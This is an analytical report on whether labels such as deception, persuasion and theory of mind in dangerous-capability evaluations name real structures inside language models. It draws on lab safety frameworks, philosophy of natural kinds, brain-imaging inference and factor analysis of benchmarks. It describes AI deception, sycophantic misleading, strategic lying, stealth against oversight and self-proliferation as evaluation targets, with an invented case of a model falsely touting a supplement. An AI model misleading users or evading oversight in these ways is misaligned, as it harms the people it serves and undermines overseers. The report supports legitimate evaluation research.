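# Do deception, persuasion and theory of mind name real units inside AI models?

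## What do dangerous-capability evaluations assume when they name a skill?

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for skills that could cause serious harm. These tests are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations. Some of the skills have technical names, such as finding security flaws in software or helping someone produce a pathogen. Others are named with everyday words about minds: deception, persuasion, manipulation, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Such words are called folk-psychological categories when people use them to sort what a system does.

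The terms "deception", "persuasion" and "theory of mind" work well enough for describing people. In a language model, though, "deception" might refer to a single skill, several unrelated skills, or part of something broader, such as general capability. A score on a deception test means something different in each case, and companies rely on such scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

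### From a label to a release decision

Google DeepMind has turned one such label, harmful manipulation, into policy. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers recorded participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group served as a baseline without AI, and the other two interacted with an AI model under conditions the company calls explicit and non-explicit steering. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again, tried to elicit some behaviour from the participants, and debriefed them. The study covers efficacy (how well the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model manipulates).

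Google DeepMind ties this work to a threshold in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a reasonable consequence. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a level. If it has reached none of them, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, reasoning that it should lack the capabilities that a severe-harm scenario requires. If it has reached the manipulation level, the company must not release it externally until a governance body accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced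 the risk enough.

These evaluations depend heavily on the inference from experimental results to the skill they name. One study uses its participants as proxies for people in high-stakes settings whom nobody has tested, and the company itself calls this level exploratory.

OpenAI relies on proxies more openly. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model within scope goes through automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and staff decide in advance which score would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and, if they stay below those scores, may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

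### Where the labels come from

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, made an early list of nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model with situational awareness can tell, for instance, whether it is being trained, evaluated or used, and a model capable of self-proliferation can break out of its environment and sustain itself elsewhere. They chose capabilities that would be useful for causing harm. Most would help an actor exert influence or threaten security, and some would help a misaligned system escape oversight. They left out generally useful abilities such as understanding text, even though these may contribute to the same harms.

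The entry for deception includes both behavior that an observer can judge, such as constructing believable false statements, and steps that would have to happen inside the model, such as accurately predicting how a lie will affect a human and keeping track of what to withhold. The entry for persuasion is plainer and describes a model that is effective at shaping people's beliefs and at getting them to do things they otherwise would not. An early test at Google DeepMind was a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model had to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

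Since then the lists have diverged. OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, although its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. OpenAI explained that a tracked risk must meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, and the capability behind it must be measurable. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion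 did not meet these criteria and that many of its problems called for society-wide solutions.

In the same revision, OpenAI split "model autonomy" into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It explained that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and is tested differently from the other two.

In September of that year, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the new level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and considers monitoring after release a better answer to many of these risks than testing beforehand.

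| Document | Persuasion or manipulation | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | A category of its own | A category of its own |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Off the list since 2025 | An example under "Undermining Safeguards", a category for further research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A category of its own, mainly for monitoring after release | One strand of "loss of control" |
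| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A critical level, still exploratory | No level by that name; "stealth", the ability to get round basic oversight, comes closest |

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near the critical threshold for cyber capability. In November, OpenAI still assessed its newest models under the three tracked categories of 2025, which are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

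The reasons the two companies gave for changing their lists were about how severe the harms are, whether anyone can measure the capability behind them, and whether a developer is the right party to deal with them. Neither company took a position on whether persuasion is a single ability inside a model. A company can add or remove a label without anyone having learned anything about how models work, so a label's presence on a list is no evidence that it names something in the network.

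### What is inside a language model

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through layers, often dozens, and each layer updates a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

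Training determines how the layers calculate. In the first phase, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal settings, called weights, to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including advertising copy, courtroom testimony and the dialogue of fictional liars. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as giving answers that human raters prefer.

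Programmers do not write a module for deceiving people or for modelling their minds. Training may have produced something like one, which researchers then have to find in the activations. Training may equally have produced a mix of habits and general knowledge that yields the same behaviour.

### Outcomes and skills

A label such as "deception" can describe only an outcome, such as people holding false beliefs after reading a model's text. It can also name a skill, meaning something in the network that produces such outcomes and would do so in other situations too.

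*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of deception on outcomes, following research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a false belief, the receiver responds rationally to that belief, and the sender stands to gain. This does not require the sender to intend anything, so a hoverfly with a wasp's stripes deceives a bird. But the formal version of the definition requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, so it also depends on the model's internal state. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs, so nobody can establish deception from the outputs alone.

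*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how widely explanations of the same output can differ. A model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety, which is false. The model may lack accurate information and have produced a plausible continuation. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence, but its training rewarded agreement with users. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The user sees the same sentence in each case and would be no better off for knowing which explanation was correct.

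The outcome reading is enough for some purposes, such as reporting how often a model misled testers on a fixed set of questions. The skill reading makes a stronger claim, that the cases under a label share their properties because of a common cause, so findings about some cases hold for the others. This is close to what philosophers mean by a natural kind. Evaluators need a claim this strong whenever they draw conclusions about cases they haven't tested, which they commonly do in three ways.

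### From tested tasks to untested ones

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that no evaluation can cover everything that matters, because researchers cannot foresee or simulate every situation. Deception benchmarks cover a narrow range. Shi and colleagues sorted 50 benchmarks, or standard test sets, by the ways a model might mislead. All 50 test fabrication, the production of false content, but only 18% test omission, where the model leaves out relevant truths. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, where statements are technically true but mislead through framing or emphasis, and none makes it the main subject. A developer who sees little fabrication and concludes that the model will not mislead by omission either is assuming that the same thing inside the model produces both.

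Representative sampling can also justify the step. A pollster with a representative sample can forecast an election without any theory of voters, and a test set drawn at random from real conversations would likewise support forecasts on the outcome reading alone. Dangerous-capability evaluations can seldom rely on this, because they concern rare situations, hostile users and applications that do not exist yet, which nobody can sample. Without such a sample, forecasts depend on an assumption about what causes the behaviour, and the cause may not be the skill the evaluation names. Shevlane and colleagues remark that results on dangerous capabilities will often correlate with a model's overall capability. A deception score might then predict other deception scores only because better models do better at nearly everything.

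### From a missing precondition to a missing danger

Surveys of the field often treat some skills as components of others. Chen and colleagues, for example, sort the capabilities behind deception into perception, planning and performing. Perception covers self-knowledge, a model of the world, theory of mind, and situational awareness, which combines the other three to recognize when an opportunity exists. Planning covers long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness. Performing covers persuasion and tool use. They include theory of mind because a system that can infer what people believe and intend can better predict their reactions, and so manipulate them.

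Under a hierarchy like this, failing a theory-of-mind test shows that a model cannot deceive only if deception requires theory of mind and the test can detect it in whatever form the model has it. On the outcome reading, deception does not require theory of mind. The hoverfly has none, and a model can agree with a mistaken user without representing anyone's beliefs if training has rewarded agreement. Shi and colleagues think that most present-day sycophancy, the habit of agreeing regardless of merit, is plausibly of this kind. Chen and colleagues call the capabilities in their scheme essential preconditions, but the caption to their diagram makes the much weaker claim that they "correlate with deception". The place of persuasion is also unsettled, since it is a component of deception in their scheme and a separate entry in the 2023 list.

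Company policies use the same form of argument. Google DeepMind treats stealth and situational awareness together as a baseline above which a misaligned model may begin to pose risks, and it considers a model below all its levels acceptable. OpenAI holds that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, though a model that passes them has not necessarily reached that level. Ruling out a capability this way is sound when it requires the skill being tested. For example, a model that cannot write working code will not automate a cyberattack that depends on new code. Experiments are needed to find out whether persuasion or deception requires theory of mind in the same way.

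### From one detector to every instance

Researchers also hope to detect deception by examining a model's internal activations. Shevlane and colleagues had already expressed the ambition of detecting when a model's outputs misreport its knowledge. One common method is to record activations while a model lies and while it tells the truth, train a simple classifier to separate the two, and run the classifier on new conversations. The classifier may work well on the kinds of lie in its training examples. But treating a negative result as a sign that the model is not deceiving at all assumes that every deception produces the same pattern of activations.

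Shi and colleagues expect a model that misleads as a side effect of training to show different internal traces from one that misleads strategically. The first may still encode the correct answer in its activations while its output is false. The second should also encode what the recipient believes and what there is to gain from misleading them. Experiments can check this prediction, but whatever they find, one of the supplement cases poses a problem for a detector that relies on these traces. If the model never had accurate information about the supplement, what it represents doesn't differ from what it outputs, and the user still ends up believing that the pills work.

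## What would make such a category a natural kind?

Whether "deception" names one thing in a language model depends partly on what makes a category a natural kind. Philosophers of science have debated this since the nineteenth century, mostly using examples from chemistry and biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if it reflects the structure of the world rather than people's interests and actions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers also include social categories and artefacts, such as money and canoes. A skill could therefore qualify even if engineers produced it.

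Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, compares gold with dirt. If we know that a sample is gold, we can infer its melting point (1,337 kelvin), its density, its electrical conductivity and what it reacts with. Sand, oil and soot can all be dirt, and if we know only that something is dirt, we can infer little except that somebody doesn't want it there, which is why people called it dirt in the first place. Philosophers call a term projectible if it supports the kind of inferences that "gold" does. Projectibility always relates two terms. For example, we can infer from "emerald" to "green" but not to "oval". It also comes in degrees, because a term can support more or fewer inferences, and those inferences can have more or fewer exceptions.

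Evaluators need "deception" to be a category at least somewhat like "gold", where knowing that something belongs to it lets them infer other things about it. If they can infer from a high deception score only that the model does well on questions of that sort, "deception" is a category more like "dirt".

### Clusters held together by a mechanism

Few categories outside chemistry have strict definitions. Most tigers have stripes, but a tiger born without them is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a kind like this is a loose cluster of properties plus a mechanism that keeps them together. He called the mechanism homeostatic, a term biologists use for processes such as the one that keeps body temperature steady. In tigers, interbreeding and shared ancestry would make up much of this mechanism. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi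 and Serpico, 2021) explains that Boyd wanted to show that nature, and not just human agreement, holds such loose groups together.

His account suggests that we should split a category if two mechanisms turn out to lie behind it, and merge two categories if they share one. The standard example is jade, a word that covers two stones, jadeite and nephrite. They differ in composition, so a geologist who measures one cannot assume that the result holds for the other. According to Hochstein's *Categorizing the Mental*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths has argued that "emotion" is like "jade".

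Memory is the best-known psychological case. Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) describes the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to relieve life-threatening seizures. Afterwards he could still read, learn new skills and remember much of his childhood, but he could no longer retain new facts or events. Researchers concluded that memory for facts and events (declarative memory) and memory for skills (procedural memory) have different mechanisms. By Boyd's rule, "memory" therefore covers two kinds.

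The rule works only if scientists can say what counts as one mechanism. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argued that this decision unavoidably depends partly on convention. For example, whether a car's fuel tank belongs to the mechanism that turns the wheels depends on whether someone is explaining combustion or a breakdown on the motorway. The number of mechanisms also depends on the level of detail. No two hippocampi are identical, so a researcher who split kinds at every difference would have as many memory-storing mechanisms as there are hippocampi. Craver argued that ignoring small differences does not solve the problem, because any detectable difference has some effect, and which effects are too small to matter depends on the researcher's interests.

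Causes and outcomes also may not match one to one. People infected with HIV in different ways develop the same cluster of symptoms, while a single infection, syphilis, can cause quite different conditions in its late stage. Someone trying to prevent disease has reason to sort cases by how people became infected, while someone treating it has reason to sort them by what is now wrong with the patient.

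The same is true of language models. Two tasks may rely on the same layer of a network without sharing any pattern of activations within it. If the whole network counts as one mechanism, every task shares it, but at the finest level of detail, no two sentences use the same mechanism. So a claim that lying and flattery "share a mechanism" means little until someone states the level of detail and the purpose. I don't think this makes the claim arbitrary, because safety evaluators have a fairly definite purpose. They want to know whether a measurement or safeguard that works for one behaviour will work for the other. Once they have chosen a level of detail that suits this purpose, whether the two behaviours share a mechanism depends on the network.

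### Causal networks, overlapping schemes and real patterns

Khalidi keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but drops the regulating mechanism. Nothing regulates the properties of gold the way a body regulates its temperature. Gold atoms have 79 protons and one of a few stable masses, and these core properties give rise to the others, such as colour, density and melting point, given suitable conditions and enough atoms. Khalidi pictures this as a network of arrows from causes to effects, where a natural kind is a point with many arrows leading out of it.

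On his account, some groups of very similar things are not natural kinds. He imagines a factory that makes identical widgets on a billionaire's whim. The widgets share a weight, length and material because the blueprint specifies them, but these properties do not cause one another, and nothing further follows from having them together. Test questions written from one template could resemble each other in the same way. A model's scores on them might agree because of the template, regardless of which skill the test was meant to measure.

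Khalidi accepts episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, as a kind. He doesn't accept heuristics, or mental shortcuts, as a single kind, but he does accept one of them, the tendency to favour one's own side. Figdor (2023), in *Muhammad Ali Khalidi's Cognitive Ontology*, objects that he offers no principled way to tell which points in a causal network are kinds. She doubts, for instance, that the properties he groups under "innateness" cause one another, and suspects that they are connected only in the minds of researchers who already believe in innate abilities. Onishi and Serpico add that Craver's difficulties apply here too, because the same causal process can be drawn with different numbers of points. For example, if a property needs one condition plus either of two others, a diagram can show one kind or two.

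In *Natural Kindness*, Slater requires even less. He thinks a cluster of properties only needs to be stable enough to support inferences, whatever keeps it stable. Onishi and Serpico think this is too little, because scientists sometimes have to consider the underlying process to judge whether an inference is sound.

Pluralists such as John Dupré hold that the world contains many overlapping kinds, perhaps more than human categories can capture. Hochstein gives the example of geologists who group jadeite and nephrite together as jade because both crystallize from watery fluids and record what happens where tectonic plates converge. Both they and the chemists who separate the two stones are right. Similarly, declarative memory can be one kind for a researcher comparing species and several for one studying how individual brains differ. A pluralist would expect "deception" to be a good category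 for some purposes even if it is a poor one for building detectors.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) describes another way for a category to be real. Dennett held, roughly, that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour because they let us predict what people will do, even if we don't know the underlying mechanism. If Anna believes that the shop closes at five, her friends can predict that she will hurry at half past four without scanning her brain. The pattern is in her behaviour, but only a fairly abstract description captures it. A tendency to deceive could likewise be a real pattern in a model's behaviour, even if several unrelated processes produced it, but it would have to support predictions. If knowing that a model misled customers in one test didn't help predict whether it would mislead them in another, there would be no pattern at that level.

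### What neuroscientists found in the brain

Neuroscientists have already tried to match psychological categories to parts of the brain, using scanners that show which regions become more active during a task. In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston described the ideal result as a one-to-one mapping, in which a researcher could infer the function from the region and the region from the function.

Mental processes and brain regions do not match one to one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, naming pictures, telling braille patterns apart and judging whether words rhyme all activate the same regions, and what should be a single process can activate different regions on different occasions. Dewhurst's *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* describes a region towards the back of the brain, the left posterior lateral fusiform, to which researchers had assigned at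 least three jobs: processing written words, processing what animals look like, and combining sight with touch. Price and Friston proposed calling its function "sensorimotor integration", which covers all three. Critics replied that this label was too broad to explain anything, since it is hard to find a brain region that does not integrate sensation with movement. A label that broad can fit every observation without helping researchers predict new ones.

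Lenartowicz and colleagues tried to decide which labels to keep by comparing brain-imaging results for five terms related to cognitive control. Response selection had a distinct pattern of activity. Working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control could not be distinguished from one another, and the data on task switching were unclear. The researchers took this as a sign, though not proof, that the five labels should be reduced to two or three.

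Michael Anderson gave up on finding a single function for each brain region. He stressed neural reuse, in which the same region contributes to many tasks by working with different sets of other regions. He gives each region a profile of how much it takes part in various tasks. One region in the parietal lobe, for example, is most active in tasks that require inhibition and somewhat less active in vision and motor learning. On this view, a psychological skill can be real without having its own brain region. Two early brain-imaging researchers remarked that nobody should expect to find a "tennis forehand area". Persuasion in a language model might similarly combine general abilities that also serve other purposes.

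### How much does activity in one region show?

Reuse causes trouble for a common shortcut called reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a region that earlier studies linked to fear, say, and concludes that the participants were afraid. In 2006 the psychologist Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used a large database of imaging results to estimate how much evidence such an inference provides. The calculation rests on Bayes' theorem:

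$$\frac{P(\text{process} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{no process} \mid \text{active})} = \frac{P(\text{process})}{P(\text{no process})} \times \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{no process})}$$

The left side gives the odds that the process is happening once the researcher has seen the activity. The first fraction on the right gives the odds beforehand, and the last measures how selective the region is.

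As an invented example, suppose half of all tasks involve fear, so the odds that a given task does are 1 to 1. The region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and 40% of those that don't. Activity is therefore twice as likely when a task involves fear, so observing it raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. The researcher has not learned much, having started at 50%. If the region were active in only 5% of the tasks that don't involve fear, the same observation would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

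The conclusion also depends on how common fear is to begin with. If only one task in ten involves fear, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Activity in the less selective region raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, so the participants are still probably not afraid.

Poldrack found with real data that reverse inference provides some information but is fairly weak, because many different tasks tend to activate the same region. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that reads a language model's activations. Even a classifier that responds to nearly every lie may give poor evidence of lying if it also responds to fiction, sarcasm and honest talk about liars.

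### Should folk categories leave science?

Decades before these debates about brain scans, Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich had argued that everyday psychology might be a failed theory, and that a mature science of the mind would do without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares the most radical view to saying that psychology stands where alchemy stood before modern chemistry. The argument, which Hochstein gives in a summary by the philosopher Edouard Machery, runs roughly as follows:

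1. The word "belief" gets its meaning from the generalizations people accept about beliefs, for instance that people act on them to get what they want.
2. Research on brains or on artificial intelligence shows that nothing inside us plays the role these generalizations describe.
3. If nothing plays that role, the word refers to nothing, and there are no beliefs.
4. Science should drop categories that refer to nothing.

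Stich later came to doubt that a mistaken theory's terms must refer to nothing. People who thought whales were fish had a false theory, but they were still talking about whales. If words refer to whatever people have been in causal contact with, new findings may call for a better account of belief without showing that beliefs don't exist.

Dewhurst rejects an earlier assumption in the argument, that everyday talk describes what happens inside the head. On his account, saying that someone believes something means that they are disposed to act as though it were true. Folk psychology describes whole persons and neuroscience describes the mechanisms that produce their behaviour, so a mismatch between the two refutes neither. Dewhurst accepts that, as a consequence, neuroscientists may have to replace folk terms in their own work.

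This seems right about ordinary conversation, and it gives evaluators part of what they want, because they could say that a model is disposed to deceive without taking any view of its activations. But they would have no reason to expect a single internal signature of deception, and they would need evidence from more than one kind of situation to establish the disposition. It is also unclear whether the "whole person" in a language model would be the network or the character it presents.

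Hochstein argues against the idea that science needs a single correct set of categories. Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they study its flow through pipes and as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion. They keep the first description even though the second is truer to what water is made of. He argues that psychologists also have several tasks, including predicting, explaining, diagnosing and teaching, and that one set of categories will not suit them all. He concludes that failing to match the underlying mechanisms is not enough reason to abandon a category such as "emotion". He does not claim that every useful category should be kept, and he leaves open whether "emotion" should be.

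In the summary of his book *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi also replies that scientists often sort cognitive states by their history and relation to the environment, but tend to sort neural states by what is inside the brain. For example, a memory counts as episodic partly because of the event in a person's life that it came from. One cognitive kind may therefore correspond to several neural kinds, and vice versa, without either classification being wrong. Figdor also expects such mappings but disagrees with his explanation, because biologists classify brains partly by their evolutionary history too.

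This matters for deception whichever of them is right. A network might use the same process to write "this pill cures anxiety" as a line for a character in a novel and as an answer to a customer in a pharmacy. Only the customer is deceived, and the difference lies partly in who is reading and why. Even a well-built internal detector could miss that difference.

### Homology, and whether a network can share one with a brain

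Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, borrow a method from biology. Biologists count a human arm, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing as the same trait, a homology, because they share a structure and a common origin, even though they do different jobs. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin look alike and do the same job, but they are only analogous because they evolved separately and have different structures.

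Cognitive abilities leave no fossils, so Krickel and Goddu look to development. Some developmental mechanisms determine which trait an organism grows, while others only adjust the trait's size or colour. In insects, for example, switching off the gene Ultrabithorax makes a forewing grow where a hindwing should be. Krickel and Goddu propose that two cognitive abilities are the same if and only if the same mechanism of the first kind produces them. Whether birdsong and human grammar draw on the same ability would then depend on how young birds and children acquire them, through their brains, their practice and what they hear from adults.

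Krickel and Goddu use episodic memory as their worked example. Human infants, and apparently young monkeys and rodents, do not form lasting memories of their early life. One hypothesis is that the hippocampal cells that represent places need tuning, which starts only when the young animal moves around by itself. If so, the same developmental process would produce episodic memory in all these species. Krickel and Goddu present this as a sketch. Moving around is probably not sufficient for episodic memory, and the same process probably serves other abilities.

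They do not discuss artificial networks, but their criteria lead to a fairly clear answer. A language model has no ancestor in common with humans from which it could have inherited theory of mind. It doesn't develop like a child either, since its training involves no hippocampus and no crawling. "Learning from other people's language" describes both processes, but it is too general to identify a particular ability. The model does learn from human writing, but that writing is a product of human minds, not the process by which those minds developed. If a model works out what people believe, its ability is therefore more like the shark's fin than the whale's flipper. It may do the same job as the human ability, but a psychologist cannot assume that whatever accompanies the ability in children will also accompany it in the model.

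Homology between models is much easier to defend. Developers often train several assistants from one pretrained network, which is their common ancestor in a fairly literal sense. An ability already present in that network could be the same trait in all its descendants, even where later training has changed how it shows. By the same reasoning, flattery and lying might be different traits, however similar they look, if the flattery came from rewards for agreeing with users and the lying came from some other part of training.

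### Four tests

These accounts differ on what a natural kind is, but they suggest four things researchers can look for in a model. The grouping is this report's own.

| Test | What a label must do to pass | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation | Performance on tasks under the label rises and falls together, beyond what general capability explains | Boyd's and Slater's clusters of properties |
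| Shared mechanism | Those tasks use the same internal parts | Boyd's mechanisms, and the argument for splitting "memory" |
| Selectivity | Tasks outside the label do not use those parts | Poldrack's analysis of reverse inference |
| Projection | A finding in one setting predicts what happens in others | Khalidi's contrast between gold and dirt |

Covariation is close to what psychologists examine when they assess construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Krickel and Goddu would not require covariation. Arms and wings are the same trait, yet we don't expect animals that climb well to fly well. Krickel and Goddu would also want to know how training produced an ability, which none of the four tests addresses directly.

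The shared-mechanism test has the most opponents. Slater and Khalidi both allow kinds without a single mechanism, and Dewhurst and Dennett would say that everyday psychological words were never about mechanisms. Craver might accept the test but would ask who chose the level of detail. Anderson would object to the selectivity test, since on his view the brain routinely reuses its parts, and a skill that shares all its parts with others may still differ in how it combines them. Churchland and Stich, in their original position, could accept all four tests and expect folk categories to fail them. Hochstein could also accept all four, but he would say that a label that fails one can still be useful for some purposes.

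Projection is the most widely supported test for a natural kind, and it matters most for release decisions. Khalidi considers it necessary but not sufficient, and he cites two philosophers, Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon, who deny that it is necessary. But researchers can check projection only in settings they have tried. They need some reason to expect the pattern to continue in other settings, and evidence of a shared mechanism is one of the better reasons, even if philosophers are right that a kind can exist without one.

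## What do correlations between benchmark scores show?

Covariation is the easiest of the four tests to run. It needs only a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark, and public leaderboards already provide such tables for thousands of models. If "deception" names a single skill, models that do well on one deception test should tend to do well on others, by more than their general capability would predict. Psychologists have tested similar claims about people for over a century, mostly with factor analysis. Researchers began applying this method to language models in 2023.

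### How factor analysis works

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if one gives no guide to the other, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Factor analysis tries to account for all the correlations in a table at once, by supposing that a few unobserved variables, called latent factors, lie behind the scores. With a single factor, the equation is:

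$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on test $i$, and $f$ is the model's level on the factor. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the error $e_i$ covers everything specific to that test, such as odd wording or luck. The analyst rescales the scores and the factor to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. With several factors, each test has a loading on each of them.

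Under these assumptions, two tests can correlate only through the factor. Their correlation is the product of their loadings. If test A has a loading of 0.9 and test B a loading of 0.8, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A third test, C, with a loading of 0.5, should correlate at 0.45 with A and 0.40 with B.

Analysts work in the other direction, from the correlations 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 to the loadings that would produce them. The square of A's loading must be 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The squared loading is also the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which here is 81% for A, 64% for B and 25% for C, or 57% on average. A claim that a general factor "explains 66% of the variance" usually refers to an average of this kind. Some studies instead report the factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common, which is higher because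 it leaves out the errors.

One factor can nearly always reproduce the correlations among three tests, but it can fail with four. If a fourth test, D, has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate with C at 0.30. If C and D actually correlate at 0.70, they have something in common that A and B lack, and the analyst needs a second factor. Similarly, evidence for "deception" would be deception tests that correlate with each other more closely than a general factor can explain.

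Extra factors always improve the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Many use parallel analysis, in which a computer generates many random tables of the same size and measures how large a factor appears in them by chance. The analyst keeps only the factors that are larger than nearly all of the chance ones. A factor's size is measured by its eigenvalue, which is its variance in units of one test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports a second-largest eigenvalue of 1.49 for a table of nine models and six benchmarks. Since 5% of random tables of that size gave a second eigenvalue above 1.92, 1.49 is no evidence of a second factor, though an older rule would keep it because it is above 1.

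Analysts also check how well the chosen factors reproduce the observed correlations. Two common measures are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.90, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be at most 0.10.

Even then, the answer is not unique. An analyst can "rotate" a set of factors, which redistributes the loadings among them without changing the correlations they predict. The same data can yield one large factor and one small one, or two medium-sized ones. Analysts name the factors last, by looking at which tests load on each one and deciding what those tests seem to share.

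Several of the studies below use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. It has no error term, so its components include the quirks of individual benchmarks, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

### Does a test measure what it is named after?

Correlations between benchmark scores can help show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Tests of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent evidence), and they should agree more closely than they do with tests of other things (discriminant evidence). Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model above average on one should be above average on the other.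 But if MATH scores correlate just as closely with scores on a history quiz, nobody has grounds for saying that MATH measures anything specifically mathematical.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out this scheme in 1959, warned that two tests may agree because they share a method, such as multiple-choice questions. They therefore recommended measuring every trait by every method, so that a researcher can see whether the correlations follow the trait or the method.

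A low correlation is harder to interpret than a high one. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note that two reasoning benchmarks may correlate weakly because one of them is bad, or because their designers meant different and equally legitimate things by "reasoning". Benchmarks for "deception" and "manipulation" are likely to have this problem too, because those words are just as loose.

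### One large factor

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the models' capabilities were not monolithic. But the fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as expected with so few models. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, produced broadly similar groups of tasks.

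David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed a much larger set in 2024. According to Kearns, they began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They had planned to sort the benchmarks by a standard theory of human abilities, which separates fluid reasoning, for instance, from reading and from knowledge of particular subjects. They could not get an acceptable fit that way, but they did with a general factor (one on which every benchmark loads positively) and a smaller factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Krakauer reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% in human test batteries.

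Newer data give much the same result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. By the multiplication rule, any two of these benchmarks should correlate at about 0.58 or more. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar first factor, which accounted for almost 70% of the variance, although up to three components in that dataset exceeded what chance would produce.

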